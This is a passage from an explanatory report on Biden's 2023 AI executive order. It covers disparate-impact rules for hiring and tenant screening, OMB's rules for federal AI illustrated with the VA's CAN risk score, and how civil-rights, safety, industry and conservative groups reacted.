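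If a hiring tool has an "adverse impact" (in effect, a disparate impact) on a race, sex or ethnic group, contractors must also show that it measures something relevant to the job, assess it regularly for bias and explore less discriminatory alternatives. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if a résumé scanner passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the four-fifths (80%) threshold.

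The voluntary practices include telling applicants about the AI, keeping meaningful human oversight, and routinely monitoring for adverse impact. I think the monitoring should be required, because a contractor has firm duties once a tool has an adverse impact but is only encouraged to keep checking for one. OFCCP could still find an adverse impact itself, because it examined AI tools during its compliance reviews.

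### A landlord and a tenant-screening score

Suppose a landlord uses a screening service that rejects anyone with a credit score of 700 or below. Neither asks about race. The service rejects a Black applicant with a score of 650 who has always paid her rent on time.

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in renting because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or family status. The applicant has no evidence that anyone meant to exclude Black tenants, so she would bring a disparate-impact claim, which the Supreme Court accepted under the Act in 2015. In its guidance on tenant screening, HUD (2024) sets out the three steps of such a case:

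1. **The applicant must prove an unequal effect.** She could start with the national figures that HUD cites: more than half of white households have scores above 700, compared with 21% of Black households. If the landlord's applicants matched those figures, Black applicants would pass at less than half the rate of white ones. The landlord could reply that the local pool of renters is different.
2. **The landlord must prove that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose.** Getting the rent paid is certainly legitimate. But lenders use credit scores to predict whether people will repay loans, and HUD knew of no study showing that the scores predict a successful tenancy.
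3. **If the landlord succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory policy would work.** She might suggest that the landlord consider her record of paying rent, or ignore the score when a cosigner meets the financial requirements.

The landlord would be responsible even if the screening company chose the cutoff. HUD believed the company could be liable too, since its score or recommendation often determines the outcome in practice. Two federal courts had also held that screening companies can be liable in some circumstances, though one later found that the plaintiff had not proved that the company made housing unavailable.

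Most of this would apply equally to a landlord who uses a paper checklist. HUD's advice on AI adds that a model can combine many factors into a proxy for race. An opaque model also makes the second step harder for the landlord, because it is hard to prove that a criterion is necessary when nobody can identify it. HUD recommended using models that people can interpret, testing them for unequal results, and telling rejected applicants exactly which standard they had missed and by how much.

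A federal court in Massachusetts had already allowed claims of this kind against the screening company SafeRent to proceed in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order. The guidance added a public account of how HUD, which investigates housing complaints, understood the law. NCLC, a consumer-advocacy group, welcomed the guidance as a badly needed clarification in its statement *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*. A landlord would not break the law merely by ignoring HUD's best practices.

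HUD's second document covered online advertising. A platform's software that shows an apartment listing to the people it expects to click may show it mostly to one racial group, without the landlord asking for that. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024), HUD wanted advertisers and platforms to know that the Fair Housing Act applies even when an algorithm targets the ads.

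The Trump administration later withdrew guidance of this kind and turned against disparate-impact claims in general, but the Fair Housing Act remained law.

### Disability, health, schools and work

The last provision of Section 7 concerns disability. Some software draws conclusions from a person's gaze, walk or hand movements, and those conclusions can be wrong when a disability affects how the person moves. Biden encouraged the Access Board, a small federal agency that writes accessibility standards, to consult the public and issue recommendations on such systems.

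Sections 6 and 8 contain the order's other anti-discrimination provisions. The Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers, including on equity and the evaluation of job applicants. The Education Department had to produce resources on nondiscriminatory uses of AI, including a toolkit for school leaders with advice on human review. HHS had to set up a program to track clinical errors caused by AI, including harm to patients through bias.

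HHS also had to write a strategy that addressed bias in health AI. The resulting plan is nearly 200 pages long, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS publishes AI Strategic Plan, with guidance for healthcare, public health*, and its first goal is to speed up innovation and adoption. *HHS AI Strategic Plan Addresses Accessibility and Equity Issues* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, says the plan recognizes algorithmic bias but does not focus on it.

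In 2024, HHS issued a binding rule on discriminatory health algorithms under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programs. HHS had proposed the rule in 2022, before the order, and revoking the order could not repeal it. The rule requires hospitals and other providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools that use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In the order, Biden asked HHS only to "consider appropriate actions" to promote compliance with laws against discrimination in health programs.

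### "Shall" and "encouraged to consider"

When the order said that departments Biden controlled "shall" act, they in practice faced a deadline and usually had to produce a document. HHS, USDA, Labor and HUD all dated their guidance 29 April 2024, the first working day after the order's 180-day deadline. But some of these commands were mild. For instance, the order required the Attorney General only to "consider" offering state and local prosecutors guidance and training on AI discrimination.

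Regulators that Biden only encouraged to act had no deadline and could decline without disobeying him, but some acted anyway. In January 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an opinion on background checks. HUD cited it to support the point that screening companies need procedures for reporting how a court case ended, which matters to a tenant who won an eviction case but still has the filing on her record. But the bureau had been working on tenant screening since at least 2021, so it might well have issued the opinion without Biden's encouragement.

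The weakest wording is in section 7.3(b), on mortgages and consumer lending. In the Federal Register text, the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency "are encouraged to consider using their authorities, as they deem appropriate", to require the companies they regulate to check lending models and automated home appraisals for bias. This is the only clause in section 7 about possible new requirements for private companies, and neither agency head had to act on it. By contrast, Biden's order stated that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports from developers of the largest AI models.

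## What rules did the government set for its own AI?

Biden could give orders to most of the agencies that used AI, whereas he could only encourage independent regulators to act on lenders' software. OMB turned those orders into a procedure in the 2024 memo. An agency first had to decide whether the memo covered a system, and then whether the system was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. If it was either, the agency had to apply minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using it.

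In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had most of the AI uses that agencies classified as safety-impacting or rights-impacting, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). One of its systems, the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, estimates how likely a veteran is to be hospitalized or die. Primary-care teams use it to find patients who may need extra attention.

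### How the CAN score works

VA calculates the CAN score every week for more than five million veterans (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025). CAN consists of six models that predict hospitalization, death, or either one, over the next 90 days or the next year. The inputs include age, vital signs, illnesses, laboratory results, prescriptions and past use of VA care (List, Palevsky and colleagues, *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, 2023).

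The models use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results along with a constant to get a total, z, and converts that total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −3 gives a probability of about 5%, and a total of −1.5 gives about 18%. VA then ranks veterans by probability and gives each a score from 0 to 99. A score of 90 or more puts a veteran in the top tenth by risk, but it does not mean a 90% chance of hospitalization or death.

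### Did the memo cover it?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote that no system was "too simple to qualify" as AI. Friedler and Selbst point out that this brought logistic regression within the rules, and give the Care Assessment Need (CAN) score as an example. A logistic regression needs little more than one weight per input, while the models in the order's frontier-risk half start at tens of billions of parameters. But a simple model can influence which patients a care team contacts first.

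The memo counted a system as AI if it had learned from data. CAN qualified because VA's researchers derived its weights from 2016 health records. Like USDA's framework for food benefits, the memo excluded software that only follows rules written by people.

Young's memo did not cover national security systems, most research, or an agency's examination of a product while investigating its maker. The memo would apply if the agency used the same product to investigate someone else. None of these exceptions fits CAN, which VA uses in everyday care.

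### Rights-impacting or safety-impacting?

OMB modeled its category of "rights-impacting AI" on the Blueprint's scope. The category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a specific person's or organization's rights, opportunities or access to services.

AI counted as safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. This test was looser in that potential harm was enough and the decision did not have to concern a particular person.

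OMB also listed 14 groups of uses for each category that it presumed to belong there. These are some of them:

| Presumed safety-impacting | Presumed rights-impacting |
|---|---|
| Controlling safety-critical functions of dams, power grids, water systems or nuclear reactors | Identifying suspects, forecasting crime or recognizing faces in law enforcement |
| Maintaining the integrity of elections | Assessing risk in immigration and asylum cases |
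| Moving vehicles, or robots in places such as workplaces and hospitals | Screening tenants, valuing homes or underwriting mortgages |
| Controlling the transport or design of hazardous chemicals or biological agents | Deciding on hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal |
| Detecting weapons or violent acts | Deciding who can get government benefits, or detecting fraud |
| Diagnosing patients, assessing health risks or flagging patients for interventions | The same medical uses |

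The Department of Veterans Affairs' (VA) Care Assessment Need (CAN) score assesses health risks and flags patients, so the Office of Management and Budget presumed it to be both rights-impacting and safety-impacting if it significantly influenced what care teams did. VA's Chief AI Officer could overturn that presumption with a documented risk assessment showing, for example, that clinicians relied mostly on their own examinations and that the score was not a principal basis for their decisions.

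Agencies had some room to interpret the definitions, and consistency was a problem for a department as large as VA. VA wrote a guide that classified sample uses and explained each classification, according to Charles Worthington, its Chief AI Officer and chief technology officer, in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024).

### Two meanings of "safety"

In the 2024 memo, "safety" concerned the harm that might follow when an agency relied on AI, such as a vehicle crash, a wrong diagnosis or a power failure. The AI Safety Institute mostly used the word for what a powerful model could do or help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack. The memo's categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI therefore did not correspond to the order's civil-rights and frontier-risk halves.

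OMB classified AI systems by how agencies used them, regardless of what else the underlying model could do. Using a frontier chatbot to tidy up meeting notes would normally be neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, even if the chatbot's developer had to report the model to the Commerce Department. Using a tiny model to control a dam's floodgates would be safety-impacting.

Both halves of the order's work addressed hazardous biological agents. OMB focused on AI that controlled an agency's own handling or development of them, while the reporting rule addressed the risk of outsiders using a company's model to make a weapon.

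Both the memo's categories came from section 10 of the order, and CAN could belong to both without having any dangerous capability. OMB mentioned dual-use foundation models mainly in its advice on purchasing, where it encouraged agencies to require adequate testing and safeguards from vendors.

### The practices for both categories

Agencies had to apply these practices to any system in either category:

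- **Impact assessment:** Record the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality, and do not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks.
- **Real-world testing:** Show that the system works under conditions close to those in which people will use it.
- **Independent evaluation:** Have someone who was not directly involved in developing the system review the assessment and test results.
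- **Monitoring:** Watch for declining performance and new risks, repeat the real-world tests at least once a year, and fix serious problems or stop using the system.
- **Operator training:** Teach staff to interpret the output and not to trust it too readily.
- **Human oversight:** Identify the decisions that AI may not make without a person, and provide a fail-safe where nobody could step in quickly enough.
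- **Public notice:** Describe the system in plain language in the agency's use-case inventory, and tell people when a service that is likely to affect them relies on it.

Agencies had to complete the first three before using a new system, or by the December deadline for an existing one. The others continued as long as the system was in use.

For CAN's impact assessment, VA would have to say what the score was meant to achieve, perhaps fewer emergency hospital stays, and how it would measure that. Worthington said VA would also compare its systems with alternatives that did not use AI. Showing that the score helps is harder than checking whether its predictions are accurate, because a veteran may be very likely to go into hospital for a reason that no extra appointment could prevent.

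Kolla and colleagues ran the kind of check that the memo required for testing and monitoring, though they used data from 2016 to 2021 and were not checking compliance. They recalculated veterans' CAN scores for each December and compared them with hospitalizations and deaths over the next 90 days. Of the veterans in the top tenth of scores in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died, compared with 14.3% in 2020. They estimated that the change in CAN's error rate had produced 18,288 additional false alarms.

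CAN still ranked patients about as well as before. In both years, the top tenth faced nearly five times the average risk and included almost half of the veterans who were hospitalized or died. But hospitalization and death had become less common among all the veterans, falling from 3.8% to 3.0%, and a patient labeled "high-risk" was less likely to be hospitalized or die than before. That matters if VA uses the label to judge how well it cares for very sick patients.

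The results also support OMB's decision to require repeated tests. The researchers found no significant change before the pandemic, so if VA had tested the model only once, in 2018, it would have missed the later decline. The decline was also hard to fix, since the model's performance still fell when the researchers rebuilt it without the inputs that had changed most or mattered most.

The memo allowed an agency's own staff to carry out the independent evaluation, which made it less independent than its name suggests. At VA, the reviewers came from the Chief AI Officer's team and from VA's own offices. Worthington expected them to spend the first year mainly reading evidence submitted by each system's owner. Reviewers working this way could notice a missing test but might overlook flaws in a test's design.

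Training should teach a nurse who sees a score of 95 that it is a ranking, and that most veterans with such a score will not be hospitalized or die in the next three months. CAN leaves the choice of treatment to clinicians, so the main danger for oversight to catch is that they defer to the score.

For most patients to understand a public notice about CAN, VA would need to explain the system more simply than it does in its inventory. The inventory, as quoted by Friedler and Selbst, describes CAN as "a set of risk-stratifying logistic regression models".

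### The extra practices for rights-impacting AI

OMB, drawing heavily on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, added more duties for systems that affected people's rights:

- **Discrimination:** Document any use of data on protected traits, look for stand-ins for those traits, compare the system's performance across groups, and reduce harmful disparities. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the system for decisions.
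- **Consultation:** Ask affected communities and the public for their views, and use the answers.
- **Notice to people harmed:** Tell people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them, and how to contact the agency or appeal.
- **Human review:** Where practicable, let people contest the effects of the AI and have a person consider a remedy.
- **Opt-out:** Where practicable, let people choose a human alternative.

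The discrimination checks would be the most useful ones for CAN. VA left race out of the models, but List and colleagues describe an analysis, unpublished at the time, which suggested that CAN systematically missed Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year.

The likely cause was age, the most influential input in the model for one-year mortality. Black veterans die younger on average than white veterans. A model that scores younger patients as lower risk may therefore give a 60-year-old Black veteran too low a score, and he could miss out on extra care.

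The finding was tentative, and several of the people who reported it were working on a fix. Still, it explains why OMB told agencies to look for stand-ins for protected traits and compare results by group. An agency that checked only whether race was an input would have found nothing wrong. VA would also have had to document CAN's use of age, which is a protected trait under federal discrimination law.

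VA could consult by holding listening sessions with veterans or asking for comments online. OMB was flexible about the method and let agencies turn to representative groups where consulting the person affected made no sense, as in a fraud investigation.

The rules on notice and appeals fit CAN poorly. OMB's examples of adverse decisions were a denial of benefits and a finding that a transaction was fraudulent, both of which a person can usually see and dispute. A veteran whom CAN misses gets no denial letter. His care team does not call him, and it is unclear whether OMB would have counted that as an adverse decision. He could ask a doctor to review his needs, but only if he suspected that something had gone wrong. For a system like this, the agency's own tests probably protect people better than a right to appeal.

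An opt-out would be simpler, since a clinician could assess a veteran without looking at the score. Agencies did not have to offer one for AI they used only to detect fraud, respond to cyberattacks or conduct criminal investigations. A Chief AI Officer could also waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or would place undue hardship on the agency.

### Chief AI Officers and the ways around the deadline

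Every agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who was responsible for carrying out the memo. The largest agencies had to choose a senior executive for the role and set up a governance board that met at least twice a year. The agency's deputy head chaired the board, and the Chief AI Officer was vice-chair. Its members had to include officials responsible for civil rights, privacy, budgets and purchasing, as well as technology.

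Chief AI Officers had to promote AI within their agencies and to the public while making sure that risky systems followed the rules, and these two jobs could conflict. Combining them meant that someone who understood a system's value would decide how to control it, but it also let an official with a stake in adopting AI excuse a system from the safeguards.

An agency that could not meet the deadline had two main options. One was to ask OMB, by mid-October 2024, for an extension of up to one year for a particular use. The agency had to explain the delay, say how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and give a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew the extension.

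An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive one or more practices for a particular system without OMB's approval. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify it again each year, and publish a summary where the law allowed.

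Waivers were a bigger weakness than extensions, which needed outside approval and expired after a year. A waiver needed no outside approval and had no required end date. The main checks on abuse were publication and OMB's ability to object once it received the report. VA had issued no waivers when Worthington published its plan in September 2024.

OMB also excluded two narrow uses from the practices: trying out a product solely to decide whether to buy it, and running a system under controlled conditions to complete the required tests. The second exclusion let agencies test a system that had not yet passed those tests.

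An agency without an extension or waiver had to stop using the system. VA planned to work with a system's owner to fix any problems first. If that failed and VA decided to shut the system down, it could withdraw the system's authorization to operate or block it from VA's network.

VA said it would weigh the benefits and risks of removing an existing system. That is reasonable for a tool like CAN, since care teams might overlook very ill patients if it were suddenly removed. But the same reasoning could justify keeping almost any system staff depended on. OMB let agencies decide how to retire existing systems without seriously disrupting essential services, but it did not accept disruption alone as a reason to keep them.

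### The gaps that the ACLU found

On the day OMB released the memo, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) praised its broad definition of rights-impacting AI and its requirement to disclose waivers. But the ACLU said that exceptions for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. It also objected that the memo did not address abuses by state agencies, even those that received federal funds.

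The complaint about national security was the strongest. OMB left out national security systems, and it also exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices for all their AI. It only encouraged those agencies to follow the practices. They help decide whom the government watches and treats as a threat, and the people affected are unlikely to find out that AI was involved.

On law enforcement, the ACLU was concerned about an exception for "sensitive" information. The exception limited what an agency had to tell the public, but it did not excuse the agency from testing a system or checking it for discrimination. A federal police force, for example, would still have had to assess its facial-recognition software, but outsiders might have been unable to tell whether it had done so properly.

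OMB excluded federal grants, including those to states, from the memo's scope and only encouraged agencies to consider the practices when choosing criteria for awarding them.

### Rules for buying AI

An agency that buys AI may depend on the vendor for test results and information about training data. Before the December deadline, Young suggested that Chief AI Officers ask vendors to help "voluntarily", but a vendor with an existing contract could refuse.

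The memo also included advice for future purchases, most of it recommended rather than required. Agencies were to test vendors' claims independently and check that a vendor had not trained its model on the test questions. They were also to keep enough rights over their data to change suppliers, and to stop vendors from using government data to improve commercial products without permission.

On 24 September 2024, OMB issued a separate memo on purchasing, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. According to Friedler and Selbst, it set out contract requirements and referred back to the earlier 2024 memo for the minimum practices. Agencies had to ensure that any AI they bought complied with those practices if it would affect rights or safety. This gave them a reason to negotiate access to documents and test results before signing, while the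 vendor still wanted the sale. OMB replaced both memos on the same day in April 2025.

### National security systems

Biden had called for separate rules on national security in section 4.8 of the order. He signed a national-security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, and the White House released the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* with it. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, including those of the military and intelligence agencies.

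The framework banned some uses of AI outright, which the 2024 memo did not. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other risky uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, agencies had to apply safeguards similar to OMB's, including risk assessments, testing, training and human oversight.

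The framework addressed part of the ACLU's criticism by giving intelligence agencies specific rules for AI. But some of the prohibitions added little. One barred agencies from using AI to "unlawfully" disadvantage people because of traits such as race or religion, which was already illegal. Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check whether agencies followed the rules, so the public had to rely largely on the agencies to police themselves.

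## Who welcomed the order, and who opposed it?

Most civil-rights groups, AI safety advocates and large technology companies that commented in the order's first days welcomed it, usually as a first step. Its main opponents were free-market groups, founders and developers who disliked the compute threshold, and conservatives who disliked the language on equity.

Some groups that praised the order early were responding to a White House fact sheet, so the early praise is better evidence of what people wanted than of what the order did. The privacy group EPIC (2023) cited the fact sheet in its statement. Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023) applauds "premarket testing requirements", which the order did not impose on companies.

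### Civil-rights and digital-rights groups

Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, was "gratified" that the administration had taken civil-rights concerns seriously. Her statement in the coalition's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* is mostly about the government's own AI. She noted that the government is one of the largest buyers of AI and saw the order as a way to put the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* into practice within the government. She also asked Congress for a civil-rights law that covers "unintentional, group based harms", roughly what lawyers call disparate impact.

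Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, praised the order in the same statement, in her role as Wiley's senior adviser. She also appears in the White House's (2023) collection of supportive quotes, this time as a fellow of the Center for American Progress. Because the order drew on her own work, her two endorsements should carry less weight than endorsements from two independent people.

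The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law praised the order's safeguards in housing, labor, healthcare and public benefits but criticized its treatment of policing. Cody Venzke of the ACLU liked Biden's use of existing civil-rights authority across the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*. Access Now welcomed the rules for federal agencies but wanted Congress to pass a privacy law and ban some uses of biometric recognition.

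Two of the lawmakers who had campaigned for the Blueprint before the signing also declared success. *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, applauds Biden for including "key principles" from the Blueprint, although this fell short of the binding rules they had asked for.

Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, was much less enthusiastic and doubted that the order would make anyone safer. Its campaigns director, Caitlin Seeley George, told Common Dreams (2023) that agencies might "do the bare minimum". If they did, she said, the order would waste another year while people lost homes and jobs because of biased software.

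Some academics thought the order's civil-rights half did not go far enough. Charlton McIlwain of New York University, in New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023), found the order strong on civil rights but weak on equity, a word it uses without defining. To McIlwain, equity meant giving the people most hurt by discrimination the power to design new systems, which goes well beyond preventing harm. Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, in *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of short essays by Newman, Dubal and colleagues, wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to audit hiring software.

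Experts also disagreed about whether agencies would carry out the order. Daniel Ho of Stanford, who had tracked earlier orders on AI, said in Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* (2023) that he could verify fewer than half of the actions they required. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists was more hopeful. He blamed the poor results of Trump's 2019 order on a lack of interest among senior officials and thought Biden's order had support "from the very top".

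### AI safety advocates

Safety advocates mostly welcomed the reporting duty because it would give the government more information about AI development. *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, from the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the statement on extinction, explains that the duty would give the White House "visibility" into how companies develop AI and manage its risks. It also praises the measure on screening synthetic DNA. But it notes that AI companies would not have to adopt effective safety practices, and it calls for binding commitments to keep them from releasing unsafe systems.

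The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in March 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, described the order as a "major first step towards regulation" in *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*. It wanted licensing next. Shortly before the signing, it had joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in writing to congressional leaders of both parties. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, proposes requiring developers to prove that advanced systems are "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" before deploying them. The plan would bar companies from releasing models that failed, which Biden's order did not do.

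Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the reporting duty sound stronger than it was. She told CNBC that it would let her department judge whether companies' precautions were enough, and said "we plan to hold these companies accountable". Experts interviewed in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) disagreed about what would happen if a company reported a dangerous model. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expected the government to block the model or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought using the Defense Production Act that way would be a stretch.

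Blanchard's doubt seems justified, since Biden had not claimed that power in the order. Toner still saw a good reason for the reports. Companies were telling the government that their own systems might be dangerous and that they did not know what those systems could do, so officials needed more information.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, described the mood among people with that worry as "cautious optimism". Mowshowitz (2023), in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, noted that the order included neither licensing nor liability rules for harm caused by AI. He supported it anyway, partly because he hoped it would "lay groundwork for regulating computing power". Some of the order's fiercest opponents also expected it to lay that groundwork, and strongly objected.

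### The split within industry

Large companies and most trade groups responded politely, and many praised parts of the order outside its civil-rights and frontier-risk provisions. Tom Quaadman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce liked its plans to attract skilled workers and develop standards faster. Linda Moore, president of the trade group TechNet, told Axios that the order would strengthen the workforce, open up AI research and improve cyber defenses.

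Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the order "another critical step forward" and mentioned both the companies' voluntary commitments and the savings AI could bring to government. Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was more guarded. He said Alphabet was still reviewing the order but expected its existing practices to fit. The White House published both remarks in its collection, which contained no criticism from industry.

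Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the order's emphasis on testing because "you can't manage what you can't measure", according to The Washington Times (2023).

NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the order. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, called it an "AI red tape wish list" that would keep new companies out of the market. Axios pointed out that all three companies also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order.

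That was probably less contradictory than it looks. A company can belong to several trade groups, and one may thank the president while another prepares to fight the regulations. The order also left most of the details to agencies, which gave companies good reason not to commit to one position. The main exception was the reporting duty, which Anthropic and OpenAI later accepted in principle.

Instead of the order, NetChoice proposed enforcing existing laws better. That is a weak argument against the civil-rights half, which mostly relied on existing laws, but a stronger one against the reporting duty, which was new.

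### Founders, investors and open-source developers

The angriest reactions came from people who build or invest in AI and feared where the compute threshold would lead, though no model had yet crossed it. In a post quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason (2023), Paul Graham, a start-up investor, worried about the government "regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". Suhail Doshi, the founder of Playground AI, offered at least $100,000 toward a lawsuit if an agency tried to enforce the order.

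Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, conceded that the order was not yet stifling start-ups or open source. He expected reporting rules to become more burdensome and to reach small companies as computing got cheaper. Ng wanted laws that make applications of AI "safe, fair, and transparent", with no reporting requirement based on training compute.

Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, said someone could build a killer robot by mounting a gun on a robot dog and adding software that detects people and classifies them by ethnicity. The software would need fewer than 100 million parameters, far too few to count as a dual-use foundation model. Fan wanted strict requirements, perhaps even audits, for uses such as healthcare and self-driving cars.

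Ng and Fan were therefore asking for rules designed more like the order's civil-rights half, which focused on what people do with AI. Mowshowitz replied that most of the order already dealt with particular applications and harms. He also argued that their approach fails for the most capable models, because users can modify a published model for any purpose, and policing every use would require far more surveillance than watching a few huge training runs.

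That is a good reply if a model is dangerous in itself, but it does not answer Fan's example, which a threshold for large models would miss.

Some in this group viewed the order favorably. The Center for American Entrepreneurship (2023) applauded it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who favor open AI research, thought it was good news for openness on balance. They noted that it did not require licenses and that its reporting threshold was well above the level any open-source project had reached.

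### Conservative and libertarian critics

Libertarians mainly attacked the order as regulation. Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023) accuses Biden of imitating Europe's technology policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that agencies would turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime". Ronald Bailey of Reason doubted that slowing American developers would help national defense, since foreign competitors would be free to catch up.

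Thierer's worry was a reasonable prediction, because officials did hope to make some of the guidance mandatory, but it did not yet describe the order as it stood in October 2023.

Other conservatives objected to the equity provisions. Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute said the order would make AI companies address "algorithmic discrimination" and would embed critical race theory in "every aspect of AI". Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a group founded by the former Trump official Stephen Miller, predicted race-based benefits, tax audits and prosecutions, with no human making the decisions.

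Both descriptions were inaccurate. Biden addressed the discrimination provisions to agencies, not AI companies, and the human review he asked for was close to the opposite of what Hamilton feared. But the order endorsed "equity" and action against disparate impacts, so conservatives who reject those ideas had a real disagreement with it.

Jon Schweppe of the conservative American Principles Project called the concerns behind the order "warranted" in Fox News' *Expert warns Biden's AI order has 'wrong priorities' despite some positive reviews*. The writer Matthew Yglesias suggested giving the administration's AI safety work little coverage, because a high profile would push Republicans to oppose it.

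Criticism in 2024 focused on the frontier-risk half. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the lawmakers to whom the Future of Life Institute had addressed its letter, objected in June to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. A letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website accused the think tank of close ties to big technology companies that benefited from the order. NetChoice, which spoke for some of the biggest companies, made nearly the opposite complaint, calling the order a burden. By July, the Republican platform promised to repeal the whole order.

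### Who supported which provision?

Some supporters had lobbied for particular measures. Tech Policy Press' *Advocates Call for White House Action on AI Harms* describes a letter, sent before the signing, in which EPIC, Fight for the Future and other groups asked for anti-discrimination testing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted licensing, said the order mirrored his bipartisan plan.

A dash in the table means that none of these groups or people took that position in their early statements. NetChoice and Americans for Prosperity are not in the table because they attacked the order as a whole.

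| Provision | Sought it or something stronger | Welcomed it | Passed over it or barely mentioned it | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports on the largest models** | Blumenthal, Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety, EPIC, Access Now | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Ng, Fan, Graham, Doshi |
| **Screening of synthetic DNA** | – | Center for AI Safety | All four rights groups in the row above | – |
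| **Action on discrimination** | EPIC, Fight for the Future | Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, ACLU, EPIC, Accountable Tech | Center for AI Safety | Rufo, Hamilton |
| **Safeguards for government AI** | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Access Now, Jayapal and Markey | The same groups and lawmakers | Center for AI Safety | Hamilton |
| **Workers' rights** | – | AFL-CIO and other unions | Center for AI Safety | – |
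| **Skilled workers, research and standards** | – | TechNet, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | – |

### Did each half please only its own supporters?

The table supports this claim for the older civil-rights organizations and for the Center for AI Safety. The Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee did not mention the reports on large models. The Center for AI Safety mentioned civil rights once, in a list of other topics.

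Digital-rights groups do not fit the pattern. EPIC commended the action on discrimination and also welcomed the disclosure of safety tests. Access Now cited the same disclosure duty in a statement mainly about civil rights. Accountable Tech praised the order on both safety standards and discrimination in a single sentence. These groups gave the disclosure duty only a few words each, so they probably cared about it less than the Center for AI Safety did, but they plainly saw it as their concern too.

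A few people and groups gave weight to both civil rights and frontier risk. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, spoke of "the existential threat posed by AI" and praised the order's guardrails on discrimination in the same statement. In The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, the student activist Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy supported both standards for advanced models and rules for government AI. The Future of Life Institute wrote that AI governance is "not zero-sum" and wanted its proposed licensing system to test for bias and discrimination as well as loss of control.

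Hardly anyone was fully satisfied, even with the half of the order they cared about most. Civil-rights groups asked Congress for new laws, and safety advocates asked for a way to keep dangerous models off the market.

### Did one half crowd out the other?

On the civil-rights side, Bell and Rotenberg wrote that fear of an AI catastrophe was "needlessly eclipsing" work on existing harms and drawing money away from groups focused on AI ethics. But they were describing the wider debate, and they called the order a step in the right direction. They thought the quarrel between the two camps had helped keep Congress from acting.

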